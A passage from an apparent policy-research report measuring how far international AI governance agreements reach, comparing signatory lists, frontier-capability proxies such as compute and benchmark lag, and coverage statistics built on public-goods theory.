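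| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 2024 | Technical network | 9 and the EU | In | Out | Official |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Political declaration | More than 50 | In | In | Recheck |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | Political declaration | About 60 | In | Out | Recheck |
| REAIM text, A Coruña | February 2026 | Political declaration | 35 | Out | Out | Recheck |
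| US political declaration on military AI | 2023 | Political declaration | 58 (late 2024) | In | Out | Recheck |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | July 2026 | Founding agreement, signed | 29 | Out | In | Reported |
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | Political declaration | 25 signatories (August 2026) | In | Out | Reported |
| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | November 2026 | Political declaration | 10 | In | Out | Official |
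| Assembly resolution 78/265, on safe AI | March 2024 | Recommendation | No vote | Proposed it | Supported it | Official |
| Assembly resolution 78/311, on building capacity | July 2024 | Recommendation | No vote | Supported it | Proposed it | Official |
| Assembly resolution on the panel and dialogue | August 2025 | Recommendation on policy; sets up UN bodies | No vote | No vote | No vote | Reported |
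| Assembly vote on the panel's members | February 2026 | Internal UN decision | 117 for, 2 against | Against | For | Recheck |

The first 15 rows are agreements outside the General Assembly. Only three include both the United States and China: the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and the 2023 call to action on military AI. None of the three creates a legal duty. Nine include the United States but not China, two include China but not the United States, and the 2026 text on military AI includes neither.

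The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers the organisation's 38 members and any outside state that adheres to it. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* put the number of outside states at ten, including Saudi Arabia. China is not a member and has not adhered, but it has accepted much of the Recommendation's content through the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text.

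The Friends Group grew from 57 countries in October 2025 to 65 in March 2026, assuming the one "region" in the later total is still the European Union. Membership requires little activity. Only 34 members, about half, took part in the group's March meeting in Tokyo, according to the same ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), and the action plan announced there consists of voluntary steps. A record with an attendance field would show how many members took part.

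The 2024 Seoul summit produced two texts that people often confuse. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement. The table lists the ministers' statement because the UN advisory body counted that one.

The REAIM summits on military AI are the clearest case of a series losing support. More than 50 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action in The Hague. China did not endorse the blueprint in Seoul, and only 35 of the about 85 governments present in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed the text there. A count of the states that have ever endorsed a REAIM document would not show this decline, because it can never fall. The American declaration on military AI is a separate instrument, which states can endorse without attending a REAIM summit.

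The Council of Europe's convention can't have entered into force by December 2026. Even if the four missing ratifications had all arrived before the end of October, the waiting period would run until 1 February 2027.

The network of government testing institutes has the smallest membership in the table, but it does practical work. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that G7 ministers meeting under France's presidency said they would begin talks with the network's members and others on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare.

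The World AI Cooperation Organisation is harder to classify. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), its founding agreement between governments sets up an independent intergovernmental body, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Agreements of this kind normally need ratification before the organisation legally exists. Neither China Daily nor AsiaOne reported any ratifications or an entry into force, so the 29 states should be coded as signatories, not yet as members.

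### Eight partners or nine in San Francisco

Reports differed on how many governments joined the November 2026 declaration. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described a nine-government effort. Targeted News Service reproduced the opening of the State Department's release, which lists "the United States and nine Pax Silica participants" as signing on 15 November, for a total of ten. The State Department's figure should stand because it convened the meeting.

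The published names support a count of ten, the United States and nine partners. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the partners as the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026) lists the same nine, citing the State Department. The EconoTimes item appeared on the day of the signing and gave no names, so its early count probably missed one government, though nobody has confirmed this.

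The Deccan Chronicle headline *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also contains the word "eight", but it means eight nations besides India and the United States, for a total of ten. Someone comparing the two headlines quickly could think they agree, when their totals are nine and ten.

A worse mistake would be to merge this declaration with the other Pax Silica texts. Seven countries signed the original Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and ITIF also counted 35 countries behind a separate AI Opportunity Statement on access to AI and digital infrastructure. The San Francisco text has 10 signatories: the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The number of Pax Silica members therefore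 depends on the text.

None of the three appears to create legal duties. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with phrases such as "we affirm", "we recognize" and "we believe", which are typical of political statements. The San Francisco text goes a little further by proposing five working groups on subjects from innovation policy to technology security, but Bureaucracy Times found that it does not say how the governments will carry out their commitments. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent.

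### Why governments sign or stay out

A list of signatories doesn't show why a state declined to sign. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined the Paris statement of February 2025, for reasons that had little in common. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech at the summit that heavy regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it short on practical detail about global governance and too weak on national security. Both refusals count as zero in a measure of commitment. But the reasons matter when forecasting who might sign a stricter agreement on dangerous systems, because Britain's objections suggest it would be more open to one than the United States.

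American opposition hardened later that year. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS gives several reasons for this position. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration argued that international efforts tend to favour burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. The administration also prefers to set standards in practice, by getting other countries to adopt American chips, models and software. Kratsios also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", dismissing the main reason for wanting global safety rules.

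The United States still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months after that speech, and it convened the San Francisco signing in November 2026. CSIS had read Kratsios as sceptical of voluntary compacts as well as UN rules, but the New Delhi text is almost entirely voluntary. The record suggests that Washington objects more narrowly to rule-making in bodies that it does not lead and whose texts might constrain its companies. This difference between speech and action is a reason to code what governments do and to keep their speeches in a notes field.

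China says every country should be included in AI governance. At the UN in 2025, it warned that governance could otherwise become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". In its action plan, published three days after the American one, China treats the UN as the main forum for AI governance and ties rule-making to closing the gap in access to the technology. The Foreign Ministry likewise presented the World AI Cooperation Organisation as a practical step that reflects the wishes of developing countries. The state-run Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) criticised the San Francisco group as an "exclusive small circle".

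The argument has merit, but it also serves China's interests. CSIS points out that rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence, and that China gains standing among developing countries as the United States withdraws. The table fits both readings. China has joined texts that were open to a wide range of states, but not those that began with the OECD, the G7 or the United States, some of which it may never have had the chance to join. Its own organisation is still far from universal, with 29 signatories out of 193 UN members.

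The UN dialogue that the United States opposed held its first annual meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The record can list only who attended, because the dialogue has no member list and produced no treaty. According to Chatham House, the meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives and help countries use compatible terms, risk categories and incident reports. Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. Chatham House says the process can't place binding limits on the United States or China. It may still be useful to other governments, because with a shared vocabulary they wouldn't have to choose between incompatible sets of rules. CSIS similarly considers the launch more important as a signal of political will than for any immediate effect on regulation.

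### How far a recount moves the answer

The UN advisory body's figure of 118 countries in no agreement dates from September 2024. Updating it requires knowing which countries the body counted as taking part. That list can be reconstructed from the membership of the seven initiatives and checked against the body's regional totals. The body counted ten of the 54 Asia-Pacific countries as taking part, and the membership lists also give ten: China, Cyprus, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The reconstruction also matches the totals for Africa (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and Latin America (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay). In Eastern Europe, Belarus is the only country in none of the initiatives.

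The recount is clearest for South-East Asia, because most of it can be done from the names on the Friends Group list. Only three of the region's 11 states (Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore) were in the original count.

| Agreements counted | South-East Asian states in none | Which |
|---|---|---|
| The original seven | 8 of 11 | Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Thailand, Timor-Leste, Viet Nam |
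| Plus the Friends Group (October 2025) | 2 of 11 | Myanmar, Timor-Leste |
| Plus the agreements of 2026 | 2 at most | Myanmar and Timor-Leste, unless either joined in 2026 |
| Plus any General Assembly text | 0 | None |

Counting one more agreement, the Friends Group, cuts the share of the region's states that have joined none from 73 per cent to 18 per cent. Much of this fall comes from adding a group that the original count left out, rather than from new participation. Five of the six states that drop off the list were already members by the group's meeting in February 2025, and only Malaysia joined later. The group also predates the advisory body's report by four months.

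Worldwide, the same addition makes little difference. Of the 57 countries on the October 2025 list, 51 were already in at least one of the original seven initiatives. The other six are the six from South-East Asia, so the number of countries in none of the initiatives falls only from 118 to 112. By March 2026 the group had gained eight more countries. Two of them, Peru and Switzerland, can be identified from the ministers they sent to Tokyo, and both were already in at least one of the original seven. The remaining six could bring the number down to no lower than 106.

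The San Francisco Declaration adds one country, Qatar. The World AI Cooperation Organisation adds between seven and 25. The exact number is unknown because the press named only a few signatories and gave regional totals for the rest. Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela are new, and so are at least four of the ten African signatories, since the original count included only six African countries. The maximum is 25 because Brazil, China, Russia and Serbia had all joined something before.

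The New Delhi Declaration has the longest list of endorsing countries, at 90, so no more than 103 of the UN's 193 members can be outside it.

| Agreements counted, each row adding to the last | Countries in none |
|---|---|
| The original seven (September 2024) | 118 |
| Hiroshima Friends Group (October 2025 list) | 112 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 111 |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 86 to 104 |
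| New Delhi Declaration | 103 at most |
| Any General Assembly text adopted without a vote | 0 |

The true number is at most 103, and probably well below that. It would be 103 only if the New Delhi list included every country that had joined anything else, even rivals of the United States such as Cuba and Belarus. The Paris statement also added a few new countries, including Morocco and Kazakhstan, and the military texts, which the advisory body did not count, would add more.

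New agreements and a longer list of initiatives together remove at least 15 countries from the original 118, and counting UN texts removes all the rest. An accurate headline for December 2026 would be that at most 103 of 193 UN members have joined none of 11 named initiatives, not counting texts adopted by the UN itself.

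## Measuring frontier capability by country and comparing it with membership

An agreement's capability-weighted coverage depends on each member state's share of the world's frontier AI. Nobody can measure that share directly, so researchers estimate it from computing power, the origin of leading models, scores on standard tests, and control of the chip supply. The United States leads on the first three. The size of its lead over China depends heavily on the measure, and so does the estimated coverage of any agreement that only one of the two has joined.

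### Computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest proxy for frontier capability to total by country, because imported chips appear in customs records. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combined these records with estimates of China's own chip production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries combined have received the remaining 18 per cent.

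China's share is larger in other units. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported for a Taiwanese news site that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, a higher share because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips and face export controls. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power. An older Epoch AI estimate, for large chip clusters in May 2025, gave China 15 per cent and the United States about three-quarters. The American share may be rising, since 何 put it at 78 per cent of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026.

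Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI computing power more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have nearly 12 per cent. If the rest of China's stock is held fixed, its share would be about 9 per cent under the low smuggling estimate and about 17 per cent under the high one. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

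Even a perfect count of chips would be an imperfect measure of frontier AI capability. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A country that used its chips mainly for shopping recommendations could score well without being able to build a leading model. National totals also don't show how the chips are grouped, and a developer that needs one very large machine can't just add up many small ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. However, skill can make up for some of the difference in computing power. Stanford HAI found that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks through better selection of training data.

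### Where the leading models come from

Counting models avoids the problem of idle or irrelevant chips. According to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web (2026), American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, twice as many as the year before. If only these two countries were counted, the United States would have 62.5 per cent of capability by this measure and China 37.5 per cent.

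"Notable" is a much lower bar than "frontier", though. Epoch AI found that US developers built every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025. An agreement that included China and 50 other states, but not the United States, would therefore have covered none of them. But counting only frontier models is too strict, because a model a few months behind the leader can be nearly as dangerous.

A compromise is to weight each model by its training compute. In a chart based on Epoch AI's database, the writer Dror Poleg found that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute among frontier models. But Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries lists training compute as unknown for many of the leading closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

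### What a benchmark score can show

Benchmarks test what models can do, whatever went into them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, k, which reflects how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. In the standard form of such models, the expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

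A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and k that best reproduce all the observed scores. A model doesn't have to take every test, and beating others on an easy benchmark raises its estimated capability only slightly.

The resulting scores can't be turned into national shares because the scale has no natural zero. A score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80. Percentage gaps are misleading for the same reason. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, which sounds negligible. On the ECI, an 8-point gap between models scoring about 150 would be about 5 per cent, yet Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Expressing the gap as time is more informative.

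### How many months China and the open models trail

Lag is usually measured as the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, came out on 24 September 2025 with an ECI of 145.28. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score on 16 April, 161 days (5.3 months) earlier. But the score had a wide margin of error, from 139.81 to 153.20. At the bottom of that range, the comparison would be with o1, from December 2024, and the lag would be over nine months. At the top, Qwen3-Max would have been ahead of GPT-5, the leading American model at the time. A single lag figure can therefore be off by several months in either direction.

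Most of the recent figures come from three analyses. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. Epoch AI provides averages over longer periods.

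| Models | Index | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average from 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | ECI | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 (China), July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, when its weights came out | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
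| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (United States), 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 5.8 | Raschka |

Kimi K3 appears three times, and its longest lag is more than three times its shortest. Much of the difference comes from what the tests cover. According to scaling01, tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Public tests also tend to understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions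 developers can't see.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the model it had matched had changed. A backward-looking lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases something better, so a lag measured on release day is nearly always shorter than the average.

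A gap in index points can also be converted into months using the trend, but the result may differ from a comparison of dates. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average open-weight gap of 8 points should equal nearly seven months. Comparing the dates on which closed and open-weight models reached the same scores gives a gap of only four months, because recent progress has been faster than the trend.

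For an agreement, the more relevant measure is how long it will take someone outside to catch up with the models members have today. This forward-looking lag has to be forecast. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027. That lag of 11 months, with a 90 per cent band from under nine months to over 14, is about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3. The gap is longer still when private models are counted, because every figure in the table starts from a public release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch.

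A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. If the danger starts at a fixed level of capability, a non-member three months behind the members will reach that level only three months after they do.

### Control of chip supply

A state can also have power over frontier AI by controlling what developers need. Stanford HAI found that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The inputs Epoch AI tracks are advanced silicon wafers from TSMC, TSMC's process for packaging chips together, and high-bandwidth memory. If capability were measured by chip-making, Taiwan would have nearly all of it, despite having no frontier developer. Taiwan is not a UN member and has joined neither the summit declarations nor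 the Council of Europe's convention. By this measure, those agreements would cover almost none of the world's capability, even the ones that include both the United States and China.

That result is useful for identifying who could cut off supply, but not for identifying who could build a dangerous model next month with the chips already installed. The state with the factories also does not have sole control over supply, because American export controls affect where the chips may go. China can replace only a small part of these supplies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

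### When the owner, the data centre and the chips are in different states

All these measures need a rule for assigning capability to a country. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with chips from Taiwan and rents it to a developer in France. A rule could assign the capability to any of the four places. If only Malaysia joins an agreement, coverage is 100 per cent under a rule based on location and zero under one based on ownership, use or the origin of the chips.

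Such cases are common enough to matter. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is almost the same as the American share by location, but the two figures measure different things, since these companies also own data centres abroad and other American companies own chips too. Epoch AI adds that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* makes the corresponding point about location: because many systems are available through the cloud, a machine's location does not settle who uses it. (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) is the study behind Epoch AI's cluster data.)

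Records of location can also be wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. An analyst who trusted the Malaysian figures would credit Malaysia with chips that are probably in China.

Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) shows how much the two main rules can differ. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries hold a position in each, either through companies headquartered there or through production on their territory. Switzerland holds nine positions through its companies but only one through its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither link alone means the government has control.

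The best rule for assigning capability to countries depends on what the agreement requires. If developers must test a model before training it further, their home state has to enforce that. Inspecting a data centre or cutting its power requires the cooperation of the state where it is located, and stopping chip deliveries requires the cooperation of the states that make or license the chips. A careful dataset would therefore record owner, user, location and chip supplier in separate columns, so that analysts can use the one that fits the duty.

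Some models are also hard to assign to a single country. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and Poleg splits such models equally between the countries. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher ECI than GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, so an equal split would have given the United Kingdom half the credit for the leading model. Giving both countries full credit would have put the United Kingdom level with the United States.

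### The statistics

Let s be a state's share of world frontier capability, so that the shares of all states add up to 1. Three statistics then describe the membership of an agreement:

- breadth = UN members in the agreement ÷ 193
- capability-weighted coverage = the sum of s over the member states
- outside lag = the number of months by which the most capable state outside the agreement trails the frontier

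If the leading state is not a member, the outside lag is zero. A longer lag is better for members because it gives them more time before a non-member can do what they have agreed not to do.

A fourth statistic describes the world rather than the agreement. The effective number of capable states is:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σs²

where the sum runs over all states. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. If ten states each had a tenth of the world's capability, the effective number would be 10, and if one state had everything, it would be 1.

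With Epoch AI's compute shares, the United States contributes 0.72², or 0.518, and China contributes 0.10², or 0.010. The other countries' 18 per cent adds at most another 0.016 if none of them has more than China, and almost nothing if many countries share it. The effective number is between 1.84 and 1.89. If the shares from the first half of 2026 (78 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China) became permanent, the effective number would fall to about 1.6. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031, with around 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for the remaining countries outside the United States. Even then, the effective number would be only about 2.

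The American share is about seven times the Chinese one, so an effective number just below 2 does not mean that there are two equal powers. The effective number also does not measure how many members an agreement needs, because a state with 2 per cent of the world's compute hardly changes the sum of squares but may still have enough to train a dangerous model.

### Five agreements compared

The next table applies the three statistics to five agreements. It measures capability by share of compute since 2022, which is 72 per cent for the United States, 10 per cent for China and 18 per cent for all other countries. Because the published figures don't divide the 18 per cent by country, the table gives coverage as a range. The lower figure assumes that none of the 18 per cent is in member states, and the higher figure assumes that all of it is. The table gives China's lag as 3 to 5 months, based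 on Raschka's December figure and scaling01's ECI estimate for July.

| Agreement | UN members | Breadth | Coverage | Leading state outside | Outside lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | 14.5% | 82–100% | Neither the United States nor China | Longer than China's; no published figure |
| Paris summit statement | 57 | 29.5% | 10–28% | United States | 0 |
| Council of Europe convention, signatures | 20 | 10.4% | 72–90% | China | 3–5 months |
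| Council of Europe convention, bound through the EU once in force | 27 | 14.0% | 0–18% | United States | 0 |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation, signatures | 29 | 15.0% | 10–28% | United States | 0 |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 24 at most | 12.4% | 72–90% | China | 3–5 months |

The Paris figure leaves out the Holy See, and the Pax Silica figure assumes that the European Union is one of the 25 signatories.

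The Paris statement has the most members and the World AI Cooperation Organisation has the second most, but they have the lowest coverage among the agreements ranked by signature or endorsement. The Bletchley Declaration has about half as many members as the Paris statement, but its coverage is at least 54 percentage points higher. Nearly all of this difference in coverage comes from the United States' decision not to endorse the Paris statement. US endorsement would have raised the statement's breadth by half a percentage point and its coverage by 72 points.

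Bletchley's first place is fairly certain, even though its range overlaps with that of Pax Silica, because all seven original Pax Silica signatories also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Pax Silica could rank higher only if its later signatories that are not in Bletchley together had more compute than China. The order of Pax Silica and the convention's signatories is unknown, as is the order of Paris and the World AI Cooperation Organisation.

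Other capability data change the size of the gaps but not this order. If only models at the very frontier count, coverage is 100 per cent for Bletchley, Pax Silica and the convention's signatories, and zero for Paris and the World AI Cooperation Organisation. If only the American and Chinese notable models of 2025 count, coverage is 100 per cent for Bletchley, 62.5 per cent for the convention and Pax Silica, and 37.5 per cent for Paris and the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Whether Google DeepMind is counted as American or British makes no difference, because the two governments made the same choice in all five cases.

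The outside lag is less robust because of open weights. It measures what the leading outside state can build, but any state with enough chips can download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The outside lag in access to models is therefore about three months at most for every agreement in the table, including Bletchley. A rule about training may still preserve its members' lead, but a rule meant to deny others a capability fails as soon as someone publishes the weights of a model that has it.

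### How the ranking changes with depth

None of the three statistics takes account of what the members have to do. To include depth, each member's share can be multiplied by a number, d, from 0 (the agreement requires nothing new of that state) to 1 (it requires everything the agreement's aim calls for):

depth-weighted coverage = the sum of s × d over the member states

The value of d can differ between members of the same agreement. Each value is a judgement, so anyone who publishes the result should also publish the values of d used.

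If only duties in force count, the result in December 2026 is zero for all five agreements. As far as reports show, the convention is the only one with binding rules on AI, and it is not yet in force.

| Scored by | Order |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Paris, World AI Cooperation Organisation, Bletchley, Pax Silica, convention (signatures) |
| Coverage | Bletchley; then Pax Silica and the convention (signatures); then Paris and the World AI Cooperation Organisation |
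| Depth-weighted coverage, December 2026 | All equal at zero |
| Depth-weighted coverage once the convention is in force | Convention (if d is above zero); the rest equal at zero |

The convention would move from last place on breadth to first on depth, but its depth score would be very low. If it binds only the European Union's members, it covers at most 18 per cent of the world's compute. The depth weight d is small because the Union's AI Act already requires much of what the convention does. At d = 0.1, depth-weighted coverage is at most 1.8 per cent. American ratification at the same depth would add 7.2 percentage points, four times the Union's maximum contribution. These figures overstate the convention's coverage of frontier AI because it exempts research.

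Some analysts will want to give political promises partial credit, since governments sometimes keep them, and the ranking then depends on the weight they choose. If a promise is weighted at 0.05 and the convention's duties at 0.1, Bletchley scores between 4.1 and 5 per cent, ahead of the convention's maximum of 1.8 per cent. If a promise is weighted at 0.01 instead, Bletchley scores at most 1 per cent, and the convention may be ahead. No published evidence settles which weight is right, so it is safer to show coverage and depth side by side than to combine them.

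### Which states join, and why a correlation would prove little

No published study appears to test whether states with more frontier capability are more likely to join AI agreements, or to estimate which features of a state predict joining. Existing indices contain some of the data such a study would need, but they were not designed for this question.

The nearest figures come from the AGILE Index, in which Zeng and colleagues found that high-income countries averaged 48 for AI development and 58 for governance instruments, while middle-income countries averaged 24 and 38. Total scores also rose with income per person. Richer countries thus tend to have more AI and more governance of it, but these are averages over broad groups of indicators, and they don't show which countries join which agreements. There are also many exceptions. Zeng and colleagues describe Ireland, Israel and New Zealand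 as stronger in AI development than in governance instruments, and France, South Korea and Canada as stronger in governance instruments.

Even if a study found that capable states join more often, or that members have safer AI industries, it would not show that joining lowers risk. Governments choose which agreements to join, and a capable state has every reason to sign one that requires little of it. Suppose five states already require safety tests and five do not. If the first five sign an agreement to require safety tests and the others stay out, membership predicts testing perfectly, even though the agreement has not caused any tests.

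Wealth could produce the same pattern. A rich state can afford data centres as well as diplomats to attend summits, officials to negotiate texts and an institute to test models. Capability and participation would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Comparing states with similar incomes would help, but hardly any state resembles the United States or China in both income and capability.

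The most basic difficulty is that a correlation across 193 states would depend on one or two of them. With the compute shares above, and the remaining 18 per cent spread evenly over the other 191 states, the correlation between a state's capability and its endorsement of the Paris statement is −0.03. If the United States had also endorsed it, and no other state had acted differently, the correlation would have been positive, at +0.12. Using each state's rank instead of its share would reduce this effect, but it would also treat the drop from 72 per cent to 10 as no larger than the difference between two states with almost no AI.

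A more convincing study would follow the same developers over time and check whether they test more models, delay more releases or report more incidents after a duty takes effect in their home state, compared with developers elsewhere. It would need an agreement with a clear starting date and a duty new to the states concerned. The Council of Europe's convention may soon provide the starting date, but European companies will already have been adjusting to the AI Act.

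## When additional members reduce risk and when they do not

Capability-weighted coverage gives almost no weight to a state without frontier developers, while breadth gives it the same weight as the United States. Either measure can be right, because how much an extra member reduces risk depends on how the risk arises and how the efforts of different states combine. For example, a state with no developers can't have an accident while training a frontier model, but someone living there can download a model and misuse it.

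### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits everybody, including those who contributed nothing to it. Economists traditionally treated its supply as the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the supply equals the smallest individual contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest.

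The economist Scott Barrett applied the three rules to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly's (2009) review of the book describes a spectrum from goods that need every country's cooperation to goods that one country can supply alone.

Suppose states A, B and C make efforts of 7, 4 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they are cutting a pollutant that mixes in the atmosphere, only their total effort matters. That total is 12, and three more units from any of them would raise it to 15.

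If A, B and C are trying to keep germs from becoming resistant to a drug, the result is 1, because resistant strains can develop in C and spread. Three more units from C raise the result to 4, while three more from A or B do not change it.

If they are looking for a vaccine, the world gets 7, the result of A's research. More effort by C helps only if C overtakes A.

Now suppose A and B sign an agreement and raise their efforts to 10, and C joins later.

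| Efforts of A, B and C | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 1 (no agreement) | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| 10, 10, 1 (A and B join) | 21 | 1 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 10 (C joins too) | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Under the sum rule, A and B achieve half the possible gain without C. Under the weakest-link rule, they achieve none of it until C joins, and under the best-shot rule, C's membership adds nothing.

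The rules also affect how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer showed that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule, where each contributor has a veto over the result, and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with participants who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

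That is encouraging for weakest-link risks, but it may not carry over to frontier AI, because a developer that skips a safety test can gain a lead over its rivals. Barrett is also less hopeful about defence against bioterrorism, which he treats as a weakest-link problem. He expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, because each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of prevention and can't rely on the others.

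In AI, the best-shot rule fits safety research most closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where even competitors benefit from sharing, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information. Once one laboratory publishes a good method for testing models, all the others can use it.

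One state may pay for such research by itself. If a project costs 10 and would be worth 12 to state A, 5 to state B and 3 to state C, A has reason to fund it alone. If it is worth only 8 to A, no state will fund it alone, but it is worth 13 to A and B together, so they can share the cost. A research agreement therefore needs enough members to cover the cost, and further members bring mainly money or talent.

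### Accidents and loss of control in frontier development

An accident in training or testing a frontier model can happen only in a state where someone trains or tests one, so the weakest-link rule applies only among those states. A state with no frontier developers doesn't add to this risk, whether or not it joins an agreement.

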